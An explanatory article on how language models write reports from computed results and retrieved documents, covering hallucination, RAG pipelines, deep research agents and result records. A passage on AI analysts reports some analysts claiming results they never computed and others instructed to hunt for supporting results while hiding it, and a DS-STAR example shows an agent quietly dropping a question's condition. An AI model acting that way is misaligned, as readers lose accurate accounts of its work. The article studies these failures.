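# Retrieval-augmented report writing by language models: staying faithful to results and fitting the reader

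## What a retrieval-based report writer does

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches relevant material and then a language model writes from it. A report writer that uses RAG turns computed results (statistics, model outputs, experiment logs) into prose, and takes explanation and context from retrieved documents. Suppose a forestry office keeps a database of wildfires and wants a two-page report on how Oregon compares with other states. Code calculates the figures, a search finds documents on weather and vegetation, and a language model writes the report from both.

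The two pages can contain errors even when the figures and the documents are sound, largely because of how language models produce text.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To answer a user's prompt, software runs the model on the prompt, adds one of the likely tokens to the text, and repeats both steps until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on a very large collection of text.

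Every sentence therefore draws on both the prompt and the model's parameters, and no step checks which of the two a detail came from. When the prompt lacks a fact, the parameters still make some wordings likely. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if the date was known. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

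Their explanation goes through an easier task: sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Take a test set that is half valid statements from the training text and half randomly chosen errors, and use the model as the sorter, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

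where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's total probability for the accepted statements differs from their true share of the training text. The proof counts two kinds of sorting mistake. Each error that the sorter accepts has, by definition, more than 1/|E| of the model's probability, so accepted errors add directly to the rate at which the model writes errors. When the sorter rejects valid statements, the model has put too little probability on them, and apart from the two small correction terms the missing probability must sit on errors. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates to each right one, which makes |V|/|E| tiny, and ordinary training keeps δ small. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

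Later training could teach a model to withhold an answer, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the expected score. They propose announcing a penalty of t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing clear, a guess still scores better on such tests than "I don't know".

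### The basic retrieval procedure

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system is a clear example of the steps, which most later systems follow in outline.

The first step is to split documents into passages, short pieces that the system can fetch separately. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.

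Next the system builds an index so that it doesn't have to read every passage for every question. A keyword index lists which words occur in which passages. BM25, a long-established scoring formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The alternative is to use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The query "how big are the fires" has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a passage on burned area has (0.8, 0.3), and a passage on park fees has (0.1, 0.9). The system multiplies the query's numbers by each passage's numbers, position by position, and adds the results. The passage on burned area scores 0.75 and the one on park fees scores 0.18, so the passage on burned area ranks first. This method can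 find a relevant passage that shares no words with the query, which a keyword index would miss, but a keyword index is safer for finding an exact name or part number.

When a query comes in, the system scores the passages against it and fetches the k best, with k set to 5 or 10 when Lewis and colleagues trained theirs. The software then joins the retrieved text to the question, and the language model writes from the combination. In one version of the 2020 system the model scored a possible answer once for each passage, and the system weighted the outcomes by how well each passage matched:

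p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y the answer, z a passage, and the sum runs over the k passages. Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and the writing model together, but this turned out to be optional. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses a simpler arrangement, in which the text returned by an off-the-shelf retrieval system, either BM25 or the embedding-based Contriever, is pasted next to the question.

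In an early test, retrieval made quiz clues more factual. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues, each with one from the RAG system and one from BART, the same kind of writing model but without retrieval. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART clue more factual in 7.1%. The owner of a retrieval-based system can also update it by replacing the documents, without retraining the model.

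In the same experiments, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no fetched passage contained the answer, drawing on its parameters instead. That helps in a quiz, but in a report it means that a sentence next to a citation may not be based on the cited passage. *FaithLens* (2025) cites work in which models added unsupported details even when summarizing the right source. The supplied text and the parameters can also disagree. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) treats this conflict as a particular problem for RAG, since the model may use wording learned in training instead of following the supplied text.

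### Deep research agents

One round of retrieval suits a narrow question, but reading for a long report raises new questions. Deep research agents therefore search repeatedly and write a long cited report, often by dividing the work among several model instances. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and supplies with tools such as a search engine.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the loop to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the text of one page. The agent alternates between the two, with everything found so far in its input, and after stopping it writes the report from the pages it collected. They use the term "deep search" only for agents that use the same loop to find a specific fact. In the survey *Deep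 Research* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), the agent plans before it searches, breaking the question into parts and then developing several queries for each part.

*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a commercial system that divides the work among several agents. An orchestrator, which directs the other agents, draws up a list of tasks, each with a query and a note on what to look for. Reader agents extract snippets from batches of documents in parallel, and an aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a short report. The orchestrator compares these reports with its plan and either issues more tasks or hands over to a writer agent. The system gives every snippet an identifier computed from its source's web address and turns the identifier into a reference at the end. Anthropic's Research feature also runs several search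 agents in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's reason, that "the essence of search is compression", meaning that each agent reads a lot and passes on a little.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), which lists products such as OpenAI's and Google's deep research tools, Perplexity and Elicit, finds that deep research agents in general are converging on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI says its tool takes 5 to 30 minutes per report and uses hundreds of online sources, and acknowledges that it sometimes hallucinated facts at launch.

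Reading more sources leaves fewer gaps in the evidence, but a long report has more places where evidence can be missing. Yu and colleagues describe agents that have incomplete evidence for a demanding outline and fill the gaps with information stored in their parameters. If the outline calls for a section on costs and none of the pages the agent read mention them, the agent may write the section anyway.

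### Computed results and passages

OpenAI's tool can search the web and run Python code on files that a user uploads, so a report can draw on both passages from existing documents and computed results, which are values that come from running code or a model on data. Unlike a passage, a computed result may not exist anywhere until the code has run.

Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues write in *Analysis Augmented Report Generation* that "not all information can be retrieved." Their system, Satyrn, writes reports from databases, including one on Oregon's wildfires. No row of the database contains Oregon's rank by median fire size, so code has to group the fires by state, find the median size in each group, sort the states and find Oregon's position. A retrieval system looks for text that is likely to contain an answer, which is not good enough here because a median over a slightly different set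 of fires can be a different number. It might return a news story with a rank that is from another year or leaves out small fires, and the wrong figure would look plausible in the report.

A second reason to calculate first is that the results determine what to search for. In Satyrn's analysis, Alaska had the largest median fire size at 969 acres, followed by Nevada at 427 and Idaho at 316.7. Before that calculation, nobody would know to look for an explanation of large fires in Nevada.

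Sterbentz and colleagues checked 3,319 claims in 200 reports against facts calculated from the data. GPT-4 with no access to the data got 47% of its claims right. With Code Interpreter, a tool that let it write and run its own analysis, it got 58% right. Satyrn, which calculates the facts before any model starts writing, scored about 30 percentage points higher than that. The comparison is a little uneven, because Code Interpreter could not handle the larger files and covered only five of the eight subject areas. GPT-4 is also a 2023 model, so 58% is not a reliable estimate of how accurate current models are when they write their own analysis code.

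Even when a result is calculated beforehand, the language model can report the right number but attach it to the wrong measure. In the paper's own illustration, the fact passed to the model ranks Oregon fourth by *median* fire size, but the finished report ranks it fourth by "average fire size". A median is loosely an average, but most readers will take the word to mean the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous fires can pull far above the median.

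### Faithful, correct and relevant

A statement is *faithful* if the supplied results and passages support it, whether or not they are true. It is *correct* if it is true. It is *relevant* if it helps answer the reader's question.

A short report on the wildfire data can be faithful, correct or relevant without being all three. Suppose the reader asks how Oregon's fires compare with those of other states. If someone had loaded the sizes in hectares under a column labeled acres, a report giving Alaska's median as 969 acres would be faithful but incorrect. A report that adds that Alaska is the largest state is correct on that point but unfaithful if the supplied material doesn't mention the size of states. "There are 50 states in total", which is among the facts that Satyrn passes to its model, is faithful and correct but would be irrelevant if it were the whole report. "Oregon ranks second"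 is relevant but contradicts the supplied rank.

In report writing, a *hallucination* is a statement that the supplied material does not support. But definitions vary. Kalai and colleagues use the word to mean a plausible falsehood, while *FaithLens* and *Context-Fidelity Boosting* distinguish "factuality" hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, from "faithfulness" hallucinations, which depart from the supplied text.

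How hallucination is defined changes the measurements. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria. The faithfulness test flags an answer if the reference text fails to support any one of its claims. The correctness test flags an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference or gives a specific detail that is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the faithfulness test but passes the correctness test. People labeled 900 answers for correctness, and seven LLM judges (language models that grade another model's text), including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, labeled the same answers. For most pairings of judge and answering model, instructing the judge to test correctness instead of faithfulness brought its labels closer to the human ones and reduced false alarms.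 Valjakka and colleagues studied general question answering, and they accept that faithfulness is often the right target in RAG. In a report, an unsupported detail is a defect even if it is true, because the reader can't trace it to a source.

A model can score high on faithfulness without answering the question. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) prints instructions that tell a judge to pass any answer the context fully supports, even if it is irrelevant to the question. A model that refuses every question makes no unsupported claims, so it scores 100%. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports a similar result for ChatGPT-5-mini. When told not to make anything up, the model scored highest on faithfulness where it failed to extract the facts it had been asked for.

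### From data to checked report

Code first runs the analysis and stores each result in a result record, together with what it measures, its unit and the run (the single execution of the analysis) that produced it. The system then searches for passages that explain the results or set them in context. Next, a language model drafts the text. It must copy the numbers unchanged, state the direction and importance of each result correctly, and cite a source for each claim that needs one. The system also adjusts vocabulary and detail to suit a specialist or a newcomer, while keeping the essential facts in every version. Finally, a person or a program traces each number back to its run, compares each cited claim with its passage, checks the account of the methods against what the code did, and sends back whatever fails.

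## Preparing the computed results

The forestry office can pass its results to the writing model in several forms. It can paste in tables and let the model select or calculate the figures, or it can have the model write analysis code and keep what the code prints. It can also run a fixed set of analyses and turn each output into a sentence before any model starts writing.

### Tables, model-written code and fixed analyses

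Tables take the least preparation, and they keep figures that nobody thought to select in advance. But columns exported from a database often have abbreviated names and no units, so the model has to guess what the names mean and which units apply. If the figure the report needs isn't in the table, the model has to produce it while writing, which leaves no calculation that anyone can rerun.

Long simulator output can also cause problems. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a simulator of water chemistry whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. The agents either received output cut to a fixed length in the prompt or had to look up what they needed in a saved file. A rerun of all 11,007 simulator calls showed that the agents computed the correct value about equally often in both conditions, but gave it as their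 answer less often when they worked from a file. This supports picking out the relevant results before the writing starts.

Code that the model writes can answer questions nobody planned for. A Python interpreter does the arithmetic, and the saved code records the method. But the code may calculate the wrong thing. In tests by Sterbentz and colleagues, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter often failed to run correct queries, and its reports then contradicted the data.

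Satyrn uses *analysis-augmented generation*, in which a program gives the model calculated facts as sentences, where a RAG system would give it documents. Someone first gives each database column a readable name, a unit and a type. The types stop the program from running meaningless calculations, such as averaging ID numbers. Each kind of report has a list of analyses, and each analysis has a sentence template with blanks for the state, the measure and the result. The program runs the analyses and fills in the blanks.

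Sterbentz and colleagues also tested passing the same calculated results as tables instead of sentences. The smallest model, Mistral-7B, got 36 percentage points more of its claims right with sentences than with tables. Larger models handled tables much better than small ones, but the gap disappeared with sentences. All of these models date from 2023, so current ones may gain little accuracy from sentences, but a sentence still keeps the unit and the name of the measure next to the number.

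A fixed list of analyses can't answer questions outside it, and it doesn't stop the model from reading too much into the results. Alhammadi and Al Jawarneh (2026), in *A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation*, describe a tool that calculates land surface temperatures from satellite images. It sends the language model only the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, plus details such as the image's resolution. The report contains these statistics even if the user switches the model off. The model's summary is supposed to point out potential heat islands, but the four statistics don't show where the hot areas are. Alhammadi and Al Jawarneh timed the tool but did not measure the accuracy of its text.

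Fixed analyses suit a monthly report because someone can check each calculation once and then reuse it, but a one-off question usually needs new code.

### Execute, repair and record

Many data-analysis agents use *execution-grounded analysis*, in which they write and run a new program for each question and take every reported value from its output. If the program crashes, the agent sends the error message to the model, which repairs the code. This repeats until the program finishes or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. The agent then stores the output.

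A program can finish without errors and still answer the wrong question. *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task was to find the three countries where a merchant's payments with NexPay, a card brand, had the highest average value. A simpler agent failed to find NexPay in the data, decided that the question was flawed and dropped the NexPay condition. Its code ran without errors but printed three countries based on payments with all cards.

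Their system, DS-STAR, adds several checks to the basic loop:

1. A script examines each data file and prints a description, including column names and data types.
2. One model plans a single step, and another turns the plan so far into code.
3. After the code runs, a verifier model reads the question, the plan, the code and the output, and judges whether they are enough to answer the question.
4. If they are not, another model either adds a step or cuts the plan back to the point before a mistake.

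Nam and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on DABStep, a benchmark that includes 378 hard questions about payments data. The model alone answered 12.7% of them correctly, and the full system answered 45.2%. Without the file descriptions, accuracy fell to 27.0%. A version that planned everything at once and accepted any code that ran scored 34.7%, but it changed the planning as well as the check, so the verifier may not account for the whole difference. Newer models probably do better than one from 2025, but the full system got more than half of the answers wrong, so a stored output needs checking even after a verifier has accepted it.

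DS-STAR+, an extension of DS-STAR, writes whole reports. It breaks an open-ended request into smaller questions, answers each with code, and prompts the writing model to cite the question behind each claim. A reader who doubts a figure can rerun the code for that question.

Some errors come from vague wording in the request. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a system that settles definitions before it looks for data. If a user asks how many adults have high blood pressure, the system proposes "individuals aged 18 and older" and a diagnosis at 140/90 mmHg or above, and asks the user to confirm. It then runs each calculation as a separate program, so a variable left over from one can't affect the next. It saves only the results it has named in advance and investigates suspicious values such as zero, which may mean a filter matched no rows.

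The paper's example shows why a definition must state the denominator. Its formula for the share of people with hypertension divides by every row in the dataset, while the sample code divides by adults only. The results match only if the data include no children.

Montazeri and colleagues tested what each agent in the system contributed by removing one at a time and having an LLM judge compare the reports on 50 questions. On factual consistency, the full system beat the version without the analysis agent in 96% of comparisons with GPT OSS 120B, but in only 42% with GPT-4o mini. The judge assessed whether the reports were consistent and supported their claims but did not recalculate the figures, so the scores don't measure how many were correct.

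### Checking statistics against plots

A correct statistic can also give a false impression of the data behind it. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes EDAgent, a system that checks for this before it writes a report. For each important finding, GPT-5.1 names something that could make the obvious interpretation too broad, such as one extreme value or a very small subgroup. The system draws a chart to check for that problem. GPT-5.1 then compares the chart with the finding and decides whether to keep, qualify or reconsider the interpretation. The system stores the decision with the original output, the feature visible in the chart and the revised wording.

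In a dataset of car sales, for example, the correlation between horsepower and sales was −0.34, which suggests that more powerful cars sell less. The chart showed one outlier, the Dodge Viper, with about 450 horsepower and low sales. The remaining cars showed no comparably clear trend. EDAgent kept the correlation but warned that it might depend heavily on the Viper. It did not recalculate the correlation without that car, because the system runs in one direction and a chart can't trigger a new calculation.

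In housing data, the mean price rose from 4.95 million for three-bedroom homes to 5.73 million for four-bedroom homes. Box plots showed that the medians rose less and that a few expensive homes accounted for part of the increase in the mean. The highest mean in another chart, 7.21 million, came from the few homes with five bedrooms and no air conditioning. The paper gives the number of these homes as four in one sentence and two in another. A stored count would help to catch this kind of error.

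Fu and colleagues ran EDAgent on 87 public datasets, and a judge model scored each report from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The share of reports with the top score was:

| Criterion | Reports scoring 5 |
|---|---|
| Organization of the analysis | 96.6% |
| Use of charts to check statistics | 93.1% |
| Agreement of the text with data and charts | 87.4% |
| Suggestions for further analysis | 75.9% |
| Information added by the charts | 70.1% |
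| Warnings about problems in the data | 52.9% |

The judge was GPT-5.1, which had also done much of the work, and it was given only a sample of information about each dataset. Fu and colleagues did not run a version without the chart check, so we can't tell from the scores how much the check improved the reports. The low score for warnings points to a weakness in the method, since the system can only draw a chart for a problem it has already considered.

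### What a result record holds

The writing model should receive result records instead of the code's raw printed output. Each record needs the value and its unit, the exact measure, the group it describes and the period it covers. A percentage also needs its numerator and denominator, and a comparison needs the order of subtraction. The record should also include a measure of uncertainty and the method used to calculate it, any known problems with the data, and the run that produced the result. In a data-analysis case in *LEDGER* (2026), the interface shows a table of missing values next to the reported results so a reviewer can see how complete the data were.

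An agent should record its judgments separately from the values it computes. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes an agent that stores a computed value together with a calculation that anyone can rerun. If the agent draws a conclusion from that value, it stores the conclusion as a separate claim with its premises and a justification. Readers can then accept the value but reject the conclusion.

The following example is invented. A hospital takes 2,400 patients who are going home and randomly chooses half of them to receive follow-up calls. Within 30 days, 84 of the 1,200 patients with calls are back in the hospital, compared with 108 of the 1,200 without calls. The analysis stores four records:

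| Record | Measure | Value | Calculated from | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30-day readmission rate, with calls | 7.0% | 84 of 1,200 patients | 5.6% to 8.4% |
| A2 | 30-day readmission rate, without calls | 9.0% | 108 of 1,200 patients | 7.4% to 10.6% |
| A3 | Difference, with calls minus without | −2.0 percentage points | A1 − A2 | −4.2 to +0.2 points |
| A4 | Relative difference, with calls compared to without | −22% | A1 ÷ A2 − 1 | −41% to +2% |

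The interval for the difference comes from a standard formula:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. The square root is about 1.1 percentage points, which gives 2.0 points fewer readmissions, plus or minus 2.2. If the hospital repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This one runs from 4.2 points fewer readmissions to 0.2 points more. Without the interval, the writing model would have no basis for reporting that the data are also compatible with no effect.

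Without record A4, the model would have to do the division itself to get the 22% from A1 and A2 if the report needed a relative figure.

All four records name the same run, say run 12. The entry for run 12 lists the script and its version, the software, the settings, the date and any excluded patients. It also identifies the data file by a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. Software later uses the labels A1 to A4 to insert the numbers into the text, and a checker can use them to trace each number back to its record. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a chatbot's claims link to entries in a table of analysis results.

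### How far conclusions vary between AI analysts

The interval in A3 accounts for chance differences between the two groups of patients, but not for choices the analyst made that another analyst might reasonably make differently, such as whether to count readmissions to other hospitals.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They gave each AI analyst a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and let it decide how to do the rest of the analysis. The three datasets covered red cards in soccer, a trial of AI coding tools, and Americans' TV news habits and political views. The analysts ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. The researchers gave some analysts neutral instructions and told others that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. They told two further groups to search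 for supporting results, and told one of these groups to hide that it was doing so.

An AI auditor, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full log of each run and accepted 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). The audit was needed because some analysts in pilot runs had reported results they never computed. Even among the accepted runs on TV news, some estimates were positive and others negative. The analysts differed in which variables they controlled for, how they combined survey years and which regression method they used.

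The instructions also affected the conclusions. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme instructions than with the skeptical ones. Few users would write such extreme instructions, so this range shows how far someone can push the results rather than how much they normally vary. Instructions that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the most extreme instructions and 23% with neutral ones, which narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it.

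Human analysts disagree in the same way. In the original study of the soccer data, 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence that referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one of those teams, the estimates clustered around that team's result. A detailed analysis plan can therefore remove much of the variation, though agreement among analysts who follow the plan doesn't show that it was the right one.

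Variation matters less if the analyst can tell a real pattern from noise. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested whether GPT-5.2-Codex could do this on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent analyzed each dataset 100 times and a scrambled version another 100 times, with every column shuffled separately to destroy any relationship between columns. Both sets of runs included changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as extra irrelevant columns or a hint that the user expected a "yes". The agent answered each time with a score from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

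A "yes" had to pass two checks. The average score on the real data had to be significantly above 50, and the scores on real and scrambled data had to differ enough. The second check uses the overlap between the two distributions of scores:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_scrambled(x)) dx

The overlap is 0 if the distributions are separate and 1 if they are identical, and the limit was 0.2. Five datasets passed both checks. Another five failed both, because the agent usually answered "no". The remaining dataset, on California schools, had an average of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, so the agent leaned toward "yes" without clearly distinguishing the data from noise. Yet at least one run produced a "yes" for each of the 11 datasets, so a user who ran the analysis once could have received that answer.

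Repeating the analysis works better than asking the agent how sure it is. Rewolinski and colleagues had a supervising agent estimate how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a higher score. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual results on real data and 0.18 on scrambled data. For most datasets, five runs were enough to settle which checks the answer passed, but three ambiguous datasets needed far more.

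Bertran and colleagues recommend that any AI-generated analysis come with the exact prompts and the spread of results from alternative analyses. It makes sense to add the model, the number of runs, and how many of them the auditor rejected and why. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a result is typical or was picked from fifty because it was convenient. For the follow-up calls, the report would give the interval from A3 and state separately how much the difference changed when the analysis included readmissions to other hospitals.

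## Retrieving the material that explains the results

The hospital's result records give the two readmission rates, the difference and its interval. A manager deciding whether to pay for follow-up calls will also want to know whether a planned return for surgery counts as a readmission, whether 9.0% is high for a hospital of this kind, and whether other hospitals have tried calls and found that they helped. The answers are in the trial protocol, national statistics and earlier studies, not in the trial data.

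An experienced analyst would also work out that a drop of 2 percentage points means calling about 50 patients to avoid one readmission, so the hospital can compare the cost of 50 calls with that of a readmission. A system can retrieve this method from reports in which experts used it. Code should still calculate the 50 and store it as a new record, with a warning that the interval in A3 includes the possibility of no effect.

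### Turning results and a request into questions

A result record contains good search terms, such as the measure, the group and the period. For record A3, the query is "effect of follow-up calls after discharge on 30-day readmission". The wording should stay neutral, because a query like "why follow-up calls reduce readmissions" tends to retrieve documents that assume an effect the data haven't established.

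*CyberRAG* (Blefari, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reports on attacks against websites and builds its queries from results in this way. Three classifiers each score a suspicious input for one type of attack, and a language model then writes a search query from the most likely type and the input's features.

The reader's request is the other source of questions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, by Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, describes a test of how systems answer such requests, run at TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems. Each request has a title, a problem statement, a length limit and a background describing the reader. In the paper's example, an archaeologist leading an expedition wants a report on theories about how the Incas built Machu Picchu, to guide the team's fieldwork. The system searches about four million news articles in Arabic,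 Chinese, English and Russian and writes a cited report in English. The main task had 50 problem statements. Eleven came with two different backgrounds, which made 61 requests, and each request was given with two length limits, 2,000 and 10,000 characters.

*Question-Driven Multilingual Retrieval and Report Generation* (Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi, 2026) describes one entrant, which prompts a language model to turn the request into search questions that fit the reader's expertise, profession and purpose. For the retrieval part of the task, each question gets an equal share of 1,000 documents, so 20 questions get 50 each. If several questions find the same document, the system adds up its scores, which favors documents that bear on several parts of the request. With the rest of the search unchanged, ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.498 when gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions and 0.589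 when Llama 3.3 70B did.

A second team of entrants, Wunderle, Schubert and colleagues, used GPT-4o to condense the request into a single search query, leaving out phrases such as "create a report" (*WueRAG at RAGTIME 2025*). Only the writing step received the full request, including the background. A single query can miss parts of a request that asks for several things. On the 16 requests the organizers had scored by then, longer problem statements tended to get lower scores (correlation −0.50).

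### Combining searches and reranking

Keyword and embedding searches miss different passages, so many systems run both and merge the two rankings. Their raw scores are on different scales, and *reciprocal rank fusion* avoids the problem by using only the positions:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d)

The sum runs over the searches, d is a passage, and k is a constant, often 60. A passage that comes first in the keyword search and twentieth in the embedding search scores 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.029. A passage that comes third in both scores 2/63 = 0.032, so it ranks higher. With k set to 0, the first passage would score much higher than the second, so a large k favors passages that both searches rank well.

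Wunderle and colleagues fetch 30 documents, split them into passages, rank the passages with BM25 and with embeddings, and merge the rankings. They then give the five highest-ranked passages to GPT-4o.

Many systems then *rerank* the merged list. An embedding search computes the numbers for each passage before the query arrives, which is fast but loses detail. A reranker processes the query and the passage together, which is more accurate but too slow for millions of documents. NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, lists a 2025 system that merges four searches in this way and uses GPT-4.1-mini to reorder the results ten at a time. Each group of ten overlaps the previous one by five, so a good document can keep moving up the list. In RAGTIME's retrieval results, the best system merged three searches and applied two rerankers. It scored 0.661 for ranking quality, compared with 0.357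 for the organizers' plain keyword search.

The top passages may all repeat one fact. CyberRAG uses *maximal marginal relevance* to avoid this. It picks passages one at a time, each time choosing the passage with the highest value of

λ · sim(passage, query) − (1 − λ) · (highest sim(passage, any passage already chosen))

where sim is the similarity of two embeddings and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against novelty.

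### Drafting the outline

A system can draft the outline before it searches and then search for each section. This way it covers every topic the reader asked about, but it may find no evidence for some sections, and Yu and colleagues saw agents fill such gaps from their parameters. The system should revise the outline after the search. If a section has neither a result record nor a relevant passage, the system should drop it or state there that it found nothing.

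Yeniterzi and Yeniterzi compared two GPT-4o pipelines that organize search results differently. One answers each question in up to three sentences, using the ten best documents for that question, and writes the report from those answers. The other takes single facts from the best document for each question, groups them into labeled clusters, discards irrelevant ones, and uses the clusters as an outline for the report.

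NIST's assessors listed the facts that a good report should contain, as about 16 questions and answers per request. They then judged the 2,000-character reports on two measures. *Sentence support* is the share of sentences that every cited document fully supports. *Nugget coverage* is the share of the expected facts that appear in supported sentences. The clustered reports scored 0.521 for support and 0.218 for coverage, and the reports written from answers scored 0.265 and 0.124. The outline may not explain the whole difference, because the clustering pipeline also read only one document per question and so had fewer chances to cite the wrong one.

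No entrant covered more than about 23% of the expected facts. Wunderle and colleagues' system deletes every sentence without a valid citation, but it scored only 0.530 for support and 0.152 for coverage. Checking that a sentence has a citation doesn't show whether the cited passage supports it.

### Retrieving ways of analysing

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ANALYSISBANK*, retrieve methods of analysis instead of facts. They argue that a language model usually applies the same few methods, such as describing a trend, whatever the data contain. AnalysisBank is a library of analysis patterns from experts' financial reports. Each pattern has three parts:

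- The *data signal* is the situation that calls for the analysis, without names or numbers. In one example, a revenue line falls sharply, but by less than expected and by less than a competitor's.
- The *analytical move* is the instruction. Here it is to compare the fall with expectations and with competitors, and to assess whether the company gained market share.
- The *reference text* is the excerpt the pattern came from. In it, a bank's investment banking revenue is down 47%, one analyst had expected a fall of more than 50%, and Citi's fell 64%.

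Language models build the library in four passes. First, they find places in a report where the analyst compared, derived or projected something instead of summarizing. Second, they rewrite each into the three parts and check that the signal would make sense for a hospital, a retailer and a defense contractor. Third, they merge near-duplicates, found by comparing embeddings of the signals. Fourth, they test whether the pattern transfers to other industries, whether two analysts following the move would produce similar results, and whether the excerpt shows the pattern. The process produced 1,422 patterns from 550 daily market reports and 3,889 from 550 reports on company earnings.

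To write a new report, the system first lists the signals in the data. Code computes some from market prices, and a language model extracts others from transcripts of earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors. The system compares the signals' embeddings with those in the library and fetches five patterns. It applies each pattern in a separate model call and combines the findings into a report.

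Gemini 3 Flash judged what share of each report's claims were new insights, meaning conclusions that are specific to the data and not stated in the source. For each model, the table compares AnalysisBank with the best of the other methods tested, which included direct prompting and ordinary RAG.

| Model | Market data, best other method | Market data, AnalysisBank | Earnings calls, best other method | Earnings calls, AnalysisBank |
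|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2% | 22.5% | 6.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.0% | 26.1% | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.7% | 21.1% | 7.7% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.5% | 22.3% | 15.7% | 16.9% |

Yang and colleagues summarize this as a rise of 1.7 to 3.7 times, which holds in every case except GPT-5.1 on earnings calls, where the model found nearly as many insights without help. Stronger models may therefore gain little when the source is a discussion that already contains some analysis, although GPT-5.1 still doubled its share on raw prices.

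With Qwen3.5-9B on earnings calls, giving the patterns directly to the writing model instead of using separate model calls lowered the share from 23.8% to 19.2%.

A new insight can still be wrong. A human annotator checked 150 AnalysisBank claims per model and found that the source contradicted 4.7% of them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15.3% with Qwen3-8B. For the other methods, the rates were 6.6% and 5.5%. Between 61% and 69% of the new insights could not be confirmed or refuted from the source alone. In one example from the paper, the model retrieved the move of relating each company's cash flow to its market value. It then compared $347 million of cash flow with a competitor's $1.1 billion and inferred "lower cash flow efficiency". But it gave neither company's market value, and a smaller company can have less cash flow and still be more efficient.

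### What limits faithfulness and what limits coverage

A report can describe its sources accurately and still miss the most important ones. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) measured accuracy and source coverage separately, using Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. In each of 63 tasks, the agent received a research paper's title and abstract as its question and wrote a cited brief from a collection of 1,062 documents. It was expected to cite the sources in the paper's own reference list.

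Chaganti varied how many characters of each source the model received, and whether the sources came from a search or from the reference list. Faithfulness here is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports. The combined score is faithfulness multiplied by the share of expected papers cited.

| Sources | Characters shown per source | Faithfulness | Expected papers cited | Combined score |
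|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a search | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| From a search | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
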